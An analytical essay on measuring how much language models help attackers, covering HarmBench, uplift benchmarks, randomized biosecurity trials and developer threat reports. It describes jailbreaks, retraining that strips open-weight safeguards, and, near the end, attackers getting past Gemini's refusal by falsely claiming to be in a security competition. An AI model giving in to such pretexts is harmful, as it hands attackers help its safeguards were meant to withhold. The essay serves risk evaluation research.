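If the problem is that testers choose requests with easily found answers, they could choose different requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *HarmBench*. When compiling its 510 forbidden requests, they considered whether a model's answer could do harm beyond what a person could do with a search engine. A request for instructions to make an illegal drug fails that test because academic papers describe the chemistry. But a search engine is little help if the user supplies several of those papers and asks which method would best suit a secret home laboratory.

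Mazeika and colleagues didn't limit HarmBench to requests that a search engine couldn't answer, because developers may also want their models to refuse requests for things anyone can look up. The collection has 200 standard requests modelled on older sets, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 "contextual" requests that come with a passage of background material, and 110 requests that come with an image. They relied on the contextual and image requests for the cases a search engine couldn't handle.

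One of the researchers took 20 contextual requests at random, along with 20 from each of two older collections, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench, and spent ten minutes searching for them on Google. The searches succeeded for 55% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, 50% of the AdvBench requests, and none of the contextual ones.

With one searcher and 20 requests per set, these figures are rough. The true shares for the older sets could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. Even if 10% of all the contextual requests were searchable, a sample of 20 would contain no searchable ones about 12% of the time. The searcher also had only ten minutes per request, and someone planning a crime can search for longer. Still, the result partly supports the critics, because a researcher could find answers to half the requests in a widely used collection almost at once. The other half took longer or could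 not be answered within the limit, so it is an exaggeration to say that everything in these tests is a quick search away.

A search engine's failure doesn't show that a model helps, either. In the drug example, the user already has the papers. A chemist could read them in an evening, and compared with that baseline, the model might only save some time.

Attacks succeeded considerably more often on the contextual requests than on the standard ones. This supports the reply that safeguards that are weak on trivial requests can also be weak where the model has more to add. But the result is evidence only about q, because Mazeika and colleagues counted any clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the answer contained faulty code.

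### Testing against open-weight models

An attacker who can't get an answer from a search engine might try an open-weight model, whose refusals anyone can remove with modest extra training. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards are together enough for most existing safety tasks. If so, jailbreaking a leading commercial model on those tasks does not show what that model adds to those tools.

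Their evidence is stronger for open-weight models than for web searches. They used a simple jailbreak to test a range of models on HarmBench's requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, and most scored above 80%. The scores came from the StrongREJECT grader, so some of the answers may have been convincing but wrong. For web searches, they cite earlier collections, including HarmBench.

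They then built a harder test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It measures what they call misuse uplift:

Misuse uplift = share of tasks completed with the strong model − share completed with the weak model alone

An attacker must get past the strong model's safeguards, while the weak model answers anything but is less capable. Comparing the two is informative only if the tasks are too hard for the weak model, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be harder and more dangerous. They kept the 4,042 questions on which three capable models agreed on the answer. Claude models refused 1,227 of these. Of those, the researchers kept the ones that weaker models usually got wrong and removed near-duplicates, which left 50 biology questions. They also produced a smaller set on cybersecurity.

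A test of whether a jailbreak gives an attacker something new needs questions that are both forbidden and hard, and few questions survived. Two Claude models had answered more than 99.9% of the researchers' original collection without refusing, so it couldn't be used to test safeguards. Most of HarmBench has the opposite problem, since models refuse the requests but even weak models are capable of answering them.

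On the 50 biology questions, a small open-weight model did no better than guessing. When it could also exploit GPT-5, it reached 51%. The gain shrank against some of the stronger open-weight models:

| Open-weight model | Score alone | Score with GPT-5 | Gain (points) | Score with Gemini 2.5 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 | 81% | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 10 | 88% | 20 |
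| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | 12 |

GPT-5 was the model in every row, but its measured contribution ranged from 37 points to nothing. The margins of error on these gains are about five points, too small to explain the spread. Some of the spread comes from the study's design. Llama scored low alone partly because it refused questions, and an attacker who removed its refusals would start from a higher baseline. A Qwen3 model was also one of the three whose agreement defined the correct answers, which may have raised Qwen3's score. And answering multiple-choice questions about biology is much easier than building a weapon. Even so, no one can say how much a model adds without specifying what the attacker already has.

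Brown and colleagues add that a commercial service can help even an attacker who has the same model at home. If a home computer produces one token per second and the developer's hardware produces 100, breaking into the service gives the attacker 100 times as much computation per hour. The service may also connect the model to tools or private data. So s1 may differ from s0 even when the model is free to download.

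### The shifting baseline

The choice of baseline also affects whether developers release a model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, but most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those alternatives. A 2026 test by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, also lacked a systematic comparison.

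Comparing a model with its rivals can hide the risk they create together. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with any one of five equally capable models. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds nothing, because an attacker could use one of the other four. Yet together the five models add 40 successes per 1,000 attempts, assuming no safeguards block the attacker.

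The same thing can happen gradually. If the chance of success starts at 1% and each of ten successive models raises it by 0.1 percentage points, no single release looks alarming, but the chance reaches 2% by the tenth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that developers share no baseline. It compares their practice with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Risk doesn't rise if every new system meets that rule, but it can accumulate when developers accept a small increase over the latest rival model.

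*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing a new model with existing ones as somewhat useful, but warns that using them as the only baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. The paper identifies open-weight models as a particular concern. A developer can quickly withdraw a closed model from service, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Once an open-weight model offers a capability, the baseline for every later comparison may include that capability.

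One remedy is to first estimate what the risk would be without language models, and then work out how much they add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement. The baseline will probably get harder to estimate over time, because recent incidents increasingly date from after attackers had language models.

The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to withhold one model needs to include rival models in the baseline, because attackers would use those instead. If a government is deciding whether to regulate all such models, it needs a baseline that excludes them. It is misleading to use "our model adds nothing beyond its rivals" to answer the government's question.

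### The threatening letter

The search-engine objection is almost unanswerable for a single threatening letter in the sender's own language, because writing one takes no expertise. If the letter would frighten its recipient with or without the model's help, s1 − s0 is zero.

The model could still help with volume, personalisation, language and anonymity. Volume doesn't show up in the original formula, which holds the number of attempts fixed. For one sender who would write A0 letters by hand and A1 with a model, if each letter frightens its recipient with probability s,

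Added harm = q × (A1 − A0) × s × D

In a hypothetical case, someone who would have written 4 letters produces 40, with q at 0.8 and s at 0.9. The 36 extra letters frighten about 26 more people on average (0.8 × 36 × 0.9). The extra volume matters for someone who wants to intimidate a whole newsroom or town council, but it adds nothing for someone with a grudge against one neighbour, who needs only one letter.

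Personalisation would raise s instead. Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own small tests that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to an individual. HarmBench includes a similar contextual request, which pairs a voter's profile with an instruction to write an email persuading her of a false claim about election fraud. Neither task involves secret information, but a search engine would not help write the message. A model could also personalise threats by mentioning a person's workplace or children. It could also write fluently in a language the sender doesn't speak.

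A model could help a writer stay anonymous by replacing the spelling and phrasing that might identify them. But the developer of a closed model can monitor requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the risk of a suspended account or prosecution may deter some people. If the writer runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the requests.

Unlike a phishing email, an explicit threat has its harmful content in the text itself, so a model can recognise it, although novelists and security trainers have legitimate reasons to ask for one. A red-teamer who obtains a single generic threatening letter has shown that the model sometimes fails to refuse. To learn whether the model would help someone intimidate people, the tester would have to measure how many convincing, tailored letters a person could produce in an hour with and without it.

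### Two cases in numbers

The search-engine objection is persuasive for many stock requests, but not for every misuse that those requests stand in for. Two hypothetical cases show how much misuses can differ. The first is the earlier case in which the model adds 0.8 successes, taken here to be a common crime with widely available instructions and weak safeguards. The second is a rare and difficult attack for which the model has strong safeguards but would greatly help anyone who got past them.

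| | Common crime | Difficult attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (A) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (q) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success without the model (s0) | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of success with the model (s1) | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Added successes: A × q × (s1 − s0) | 0.8 | about 0.5 |
| Harm per success (D) | 1 | 100 |
| Added harm | 0.8 | about 50 |

For the difficult attack, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to about 0.6. The model adds slightly fewer successes than it does for the common crime, but each does 100 times as much harm, so the added harm is about 62 times as great. Someone who compared only the attack success rates, 80% for the common crime and 5% for the difficult attack, would have wrongly concluded that the common crime was the greater concern.

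Better safeguards could reverse the order, but the developer would have to reduce q from 5% to about 0.08%, or roughly one attempt in 1,200, to bring the added harm of the difficult attack down to 0.8.

The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption of 1,000 attempts. Far fewer people are likely to try something that almost always fails than to commit a common crime. If only 16 people attempted the difficult attack, the added harm would be about the same as for the common crime, and with fewer people it would be smaller.

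## Trials of whether people do better with a model

If the search-engine objection is right, people will do no better with a model than without one, and researchers can test this. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to use either the web alone or the web and a model. Everyone attempts the same task, and experts score the results without knowing who had the model. If the task has a pass mark, the share of the web-only group who pass estimates s0 for that task, and the share of the other group estimates s1. The difference, s1 − s0, is the uplift. If there is no pass mark, uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores.

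Random assignment is necessary because people who choose to use a model may already be better researchers. Blind scoring is necessary because an expert who expects the model to help might mark its users generously. The web-only group, usually called the control group, is necessary to show how well participants would have done without the model.

"Uplift" suggests an improvement, but people sometimes do slightly worse with a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label partly for this reason. The word is also ambiguous, because safety researchers usually mean a dangerous gain in ability, while researchers who study human performance mean any gain.

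Researchers can't ask trial participants to carry out an attack, so they use a safer task that stands in for part of one, such as writing a plan, answering exam questions or growing harmless cells. Uplift on such a task is only a rough guide to s1 − s0 in the formula for added harm, because s1 and s0 refer to completed attacks.

### A hackathon without a control group

In 2023 researchers retrained a copy of Llama 2 to remove its safeguards, then held a hackathon with both versions. Participants pretended to want mass casualties and asked each version how to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The original usually refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. The researchers argued that releasing the parameters of more capable models would spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and they proposed making developers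 legally liable for the damage.

The hackathon compared two versions of one model. Nobody was limited to a search engine, so the result is evidence that retraining removes safeguards (in the formula, that q is close to 1 for an open-weight model) but almost no evidence about s1 − s0. The researchers wrote that online sources contained enough information to map out several routes to the virus. When participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the altered model to see whether it could have supplied the missing piece. They concluded that it could guide someone along the easiest route in 30 minutes if that person could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which few novices could do.

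Critics asked what the model had provided beyond a Google search. One of the researchers replied that the paper was mainly about future models, that he was unsure whether Llama 2 was more useful than a search engine, and that a controlled study would help settle the question. That position is reasonable, but it means the hackathon isn't evidence that the model made anyone more dangerous.

In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise had no comparison with what the students could have found on the internet.

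### The first controlled trials

Two controlled trials appeared in January 2024. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran one of them at RAND, a US research institute, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three people had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to plan a biological attack. There were four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The main measure combined the two kinds of score:

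Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

If a plan is good in one respect and very weak in the other, this formula gives it a lower score than a simple average would. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability of 2.37 instead of about 2.9.

Plans from the web-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point in either direction, so the data are compatible with a model raising scores by half a point or lowering them by a full point.

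Judging by the chat logs, one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, which mixed q with s1 in the formula. A null result could mean that the models had little useful information or that their safeguards withheld it.

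Mouton and colleagues also ran three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model, and the people on a team seemed to matter more than the model did. Two teams that knew little about biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. A team skilled at jailbreaking produced the best, but its logs showed that the jailbreaks had contributed little and that its members had mostly read the scientific literature carefully. Its score was also somewhat inflated, because the experts scored its plan without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

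The other trial was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written research tasks in a session of up to five hours. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

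GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and by 0.25 points for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists had a special version that didn't refuse, which may be one reason they gained more. GPT-4 saved no time. Answers written with it were somewhat more complete, but OpenAI cautioned that this might only reflect models' tendency to write long answers. OpenAI also acknowledged that 100 people were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

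Some claims based on these results were stronger than the results could support. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected to RAND's announcement that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. His reason was that the trial had tested only the writing of plans. He thought that OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", might also be an overstatement.

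Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence a year later and found four published studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Three of them compared the models with the internet, and the contractor Gryphon Scientific worked on all three. The third was Anthropic's test of Claude 3, for which the company reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to tell whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that finding information is only an early stage of an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

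That was a fair summary of the little research available. But three small studies that found no clear effect are weak evidence that there was no effect, and the review includes no trial of the more capable models released in 2025.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude 4

By then Anthropic was already testing such models on novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's trials, in which novices worked with Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4 over a sustained period. The trials found notable uplift on a task about acquiring biological weapons. This contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to place Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category, AI Safety Level 3.

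Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Trials this small can easily produce a large difference between groups by chance. In a group of five, one unusually able person who scores 50 points above the rest raises the group's average by 10 points.

Anthropic could still reasonably act on such a result. A developer has to choose its safeguards before it releases a model, and adding unneeded safeguards is a much smaller mistake than leaving out needed ones, at least where the possible harm is a pandemic. But the decision to add safeguards is not further evidence of the uplift, so people who cite the stricter category as proof that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous are counting one small trial twice.

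### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could do laboratory work, whereas the trials above all tested what people could find out or write down. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trained only in safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models.

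The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals were less of an obstacle than in the RAND trial. The researchers blocked the control group's access to language models, including the AI summaries in search results. Staff assessed the samples under code numbers, with the two groups mixed. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a flattering one afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

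The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Five people in the web-only group did (6.6%), as did four in the group with models (5.2%), so measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points. The confidence interval was wide enough to be compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the web-only group's or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

The participants with models did do somewhat better on some measures of progress. In the task of keeping a cell culture alive, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in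 a statistical model, they estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. All of them overestimated both the novices and the models. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The results count against a dramatic effect but leave a modest one quite likely, so it is too strong to conclude that mid-2025 models did not help novices in the laboratory.

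### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested models of about the same age on desk work. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and completed programming tasks from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Again, one condition allowed only the web, and the other also allowed several leading models.

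Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is far from 1, which would mean no difference.

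The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four collections for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a set of virology questions, novices with models averaged 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the web 5.1%. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The design is weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten of the 57 participants, all without a scientific background, answered most of the written questions and alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, so only part of the trial was randomised. A few participants found some of the test questions online. Participants also knew whether they had a model, and may have tried harder when they did. None of this seems likely to explain a tripling of accuracy.

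On one of the eight collections, the models made no clear difference. Both groups received the scientific paper the task depended on, and the web-only group scored 58% while the group with models scored 53%. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused. The researchers suspect that providing the paper meant participants only had to read the right source, not find it. If they are right, some of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right document quickly, which is close to what defenders of the search-engine objection would expect a model to help with.

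Almost 90% of the participants who used models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the participants were answering biology test questions, many of which a model might properly answer for a student.

### Developers' trials in 2026

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial, run by Amazon with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For most of these fields, participants had to have taken at least one college course in the field but not finished a degree in it. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story and a scenario with at least 100 casualties.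 Experts who didn't know which group a plan came from then judged how accurate and complete it was and how likely it was to succeed.

The trial had three groups, which allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of help:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plans with public tools only | Revises the plan with the model |
| B | Plans with public tools only | Does not take part |
| C | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

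Comparing group C with the first-day plans of groups A and B measures how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. Comparing group A's two days measures how much it helps someone improve an existing plan. The second comparison is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve a draft when they return to it the next day, and the design can't separate that improvement from the model's contribution.

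Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and by one measure this happened in all four subjects. Yet radiological attacks were the only subject in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed "material" uplift, which they define as statistically significant and large enough to matter. A red-teamer who had collected only the expert-level instructions would have reported a danger in all four. This is the clearest experimental case of good output not reliably improving the results of the person who had it. But Amazon tested its own model before releasing it or deciding on its safeguards, so the results do not describe the product that customers received.

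Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a smaller trial that compared how well 20 people did using Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and using Kimi K3, an existing model. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data contained one large outlier. With 20 people, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. It also did not measure how much either model adds to a web search, because the baseline was Kimi K3. It tested only whether Beam would give an attacker something that Kimi K3 does not.

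### Why the results differ

The trials with published averages or pass rates produced these differences between people with a model and people with only the web:

| Task | Participants | Difference with a model | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written attack plans (2024) | 12 teams of three | −0.22 points out of 9 | No |
| Written research tasks, biologists (2024) | 50 | +0.88 points out of 10 | No |
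| Written research tasks, students (2024) | 50 | +0.25 points out of 10 | No |
| Laboratory work (2026) | 153 | −1.4 percentage points | No |
| Computer-based biology (2026) | 57 | about +12 percentage points | Yes |

Newer models probably explain part of the change since 2024, but they can't explain the gap between the two trials of 2026, because participants in both used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift is much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. One reason is that a person answering an exam question can copy the model's answer, and on most of Zhang and colleagues' collections the best model alone did better than the novices using models. A person in a laboratory still has to do the physical work the answer describes.

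What the person lacks is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that text does not convey, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. The laboratory trial partly supports this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and a video can demonstrate a movement that a paragraph can only describe. But the pattern across the tasks fits the explanation poorly. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group taught themselves. Models also seemed to help most on that task. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Those are errors in explicit, written knowledge, and better models may stop making them.

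Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complicated chemistry needed to make an explosive. The case is good evidence against the view that a novice can never succeed from written instructions, but it is limited evidence about models. He succeeded before chat models existed, so his case raises the estimate of s0 and leaves s1 unknown. We also can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

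Participants' skill with models also matters. If models alone outscore novices who have the same models, the novices are not getting all the help the models can give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph to them. Practice might not easily fix this, since the heaviest users did no better at cell culture than the lightest. Still, an attacker with months to prepare could become more proficient than a volunteer with four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

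The difficulty of the task limits what a trial can detect. If almost everyone fails, as with the attack plans of 2024 and the full laboratory sequence, a model can help participants without enabling any of them to succeed. Tasks that are too easy create a ceiling effect. If 95% of the control group pass, the model can raise the pass rate by at most five percentage points. The best tasks are those that perhaps a third of the control group can complete, but this is hard to predict, and even experts badly misjudged it in the laboratory trial.

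Small samples also make small effects hard to detect. If a model raises the chance of success from 1.0% to 1.1%, as in the hypothetical common crime discussed earlier, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the hypothetical difficult attack, where the chance rises from 0.01% to 1%, about 800 people per group would be enough. Trials are therefore much better at detecting large increases in an attacker's chance of success than small ones, though a small increase can still matter if many people make the attempt.

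### An expert's alarm

Experts are often more worried than these results suggest. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot explained how to modify a dangerous pathogen and how to release it to cause the most casualties and avoid capture. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He said the chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The company, which he cannot name because of a confidentiality agreement, added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient.

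Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with chatbots. Many came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their replies, Anthropic and OpenAI addressed his transcripts rather than Relman's test. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that producing plausible text is very different from "giving someone what they'd need to act". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Esvelt's example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

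Both companies were denying uplift, but neither cited a trial of the conversations in question, at least in the replies the newspaper reports. Relman's test had no control group either. His judgement is still better evidence than an ordinary jailbreak transcript, because he can tell a workable plan from nonsense, and because a chatbot that volunteers an idea the user didn't have does something a search engine doesn't. But he can't easily judge how a novice would fare with the same answers, since an expert fills gaps and discards errors without noticing. The organisers of the Llama 2 hackathon likewise assumed a user who could ignore the model's mistakes.

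His alarm may also be about people the trials have mostly left out. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus with a chatbot's help but worried about experienced people. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that such people may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it, and that the logistical advice in the transcripts could help them refine a plan. The newer trials recruited novices. Of the trials described here, only OpenAI's 2024 trial had a separate group of trained biologists. They gained more from the model than the students did, though not significantly, and they used a version that didn't refuse. In the RAND trial, teams with one of the two models matched or beat the web-only teams on operational feasibility in all four scenarios, while teams with the other model did so in only two. These data are far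 too limited to show whether models help skilled attackers with logistics, and laboratory trials of novices can't answer that question.

### Bombs, fraud and threatening letters

All of these trials are about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of them measured whether a model helps people make a conventional bomb, defraud someone or write a threatening letter, although red-teamers commonly ask models for help with bombs and threatening letters. The Norwegian case is about explosives, but it is the history of one man who did not use a model.

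The results for biology don't transfer directly to other kinds of misuse. A bomb-maker, like the novices in the laboratory, has to turn instructions into a physical object, so a high score for a written plan would be poor evidence of success. Fraudulent messages and threatening letters only have to be written, so producing them is more like answering the computer-based questions on which models helped a great deal.

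A trial of letters would be cheap and fairly safe, since nobody would need to send them. Asking each participant for a single letter would produce a ceiling effect, so the researchers would have to count how many tailored letters each person can write in an hour and have experienced threat assessors score them blind. For fraud, the researchers could send test messages to volunteers who had agreed to receive them, then ask which ones they believed. Either trial would estimate s1 − s0 for a crime that far more people could attempt than a biological attack.

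## How recorded misuse differs from red-team tests

Researchers set the tasks that volunteers attempt in a trial, so they need recorded cases to learn which tasks attackers choose. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three stages in judging how likely a misuse is. The first is plausibility, or whether a system can do the harmful task at all, and red-teaming is the usual way to find out. The second is performance, or how well the system does the task compared with an attacker's other tools, which uplift trials measure. The third is observed use, or whether people actually use the system for that task.

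Goldstein and Sastry want to know what people are observed using models for, who those people are and how often they do it. Testers may worry that terrorists will ask a model to invent a chemical weapon, then find that terrorists use it to plan the timing of an attack, or that the people asking about chemistry work for a state. Security analysts often misjudge threats. In the 1980s, US officials feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to avoid detection. One cause is "mirroring", in which analysts assume that an adversary will act as they would. Red-teamers are especially prone to it because they play the attacker.

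### Cases from 2023 and early 2024

Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google made an early attempt to compare these guesses with recorded misuse. For *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), they collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited a model's normal capabilities. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, usually with a cloned voice or a fake video. The most common goals were swaying public opinion (27%), making money from products or services (21%) and fraud (18%).

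Marchal and colleagues found 4 instances of jailbreaking and 11 of prompt injection, all from research or testing. Outside research, they found only two attacks on AI systems: a tool that let artists spoil their images for any model trained on them without permission, and a chatbot that gave users uncensored answers. Text was also less prominent than in red-team tests, accounting for about 30% of the instances they counted. Images, audio and video made up the rest.

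Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may happen without being publicized. A reporter who obtains a fake recording of a politician usually can't see the prompts used to make it, and so can't tell whether its maker had to get past a safeguard. The study is therefore better evidence of what people made than of how they made it.

### What attackers ask for

Developers can see the prompts users send to their own services. Since 2024 they have published threat reports describing the misuse they found and the accounts they banned for it.

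Many of the requests in these reports look like ordinary office work, as do the phishing emails that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT for covert political campaigns. They asked for short comments and cartoons about tariffs or about data centres raising electricity bills. They also had it polish their work reports, write code to automate logins, and tidy lists of usernames. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Russia that asked for translations and batches of social media comments. ChatGPT refused, however, to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

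Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get round European export controls. The individual tasks were mundane, such as requesting quotes, drafting tenders and looking up suppliers. In another, users of a dating-app operator's services unknowingly chatted with Claude. The operator's instructions to the model resembled a normal role-playing service's, so nobody could have recognised the fraud from a single conversation.

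Requests in cybersecurity are closer to what red-teamers test. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) sought help developing malware, and about 65% wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The sample doesn't represent cyber misuse in general, because the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify.

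The tools also differed. Four in five of these accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write programs, run them and correct its own mistakes. A red-team test that grades one answer to one question does not closely resemble this kind of misuse.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and do not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. Anthropic's 2026 report also describes familiar techniques, but with individuals running attacks that would previously have needed a team. If these accounts are right, models mostly help attackers by increasing the speed and scale of their work, which a red-team transcript of one forbidden answer can't measure.

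### How attackers get past safeguards

When a model refuses a request, the attackers in these reports often try again with a more innocent reason for asking. Google describes an attacker who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it helped after the attacker claimed to be in a security competition, where players break into practice systems. The attacker kept using the same excuse for weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers who pose as security experts in invented scenarios.

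A false pretext that works is a jailbreak that takes one sentence and no technical skill. The attacks that researchers publish, such as the automated search by Zou and colleagues, often take far more work. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not observed direct attacks on leading models by advanced persistent threat groups, the well-resourced and often state-backed teams that security analysts worry about most. It had seen many attempts by companies to copy models through their outputs.

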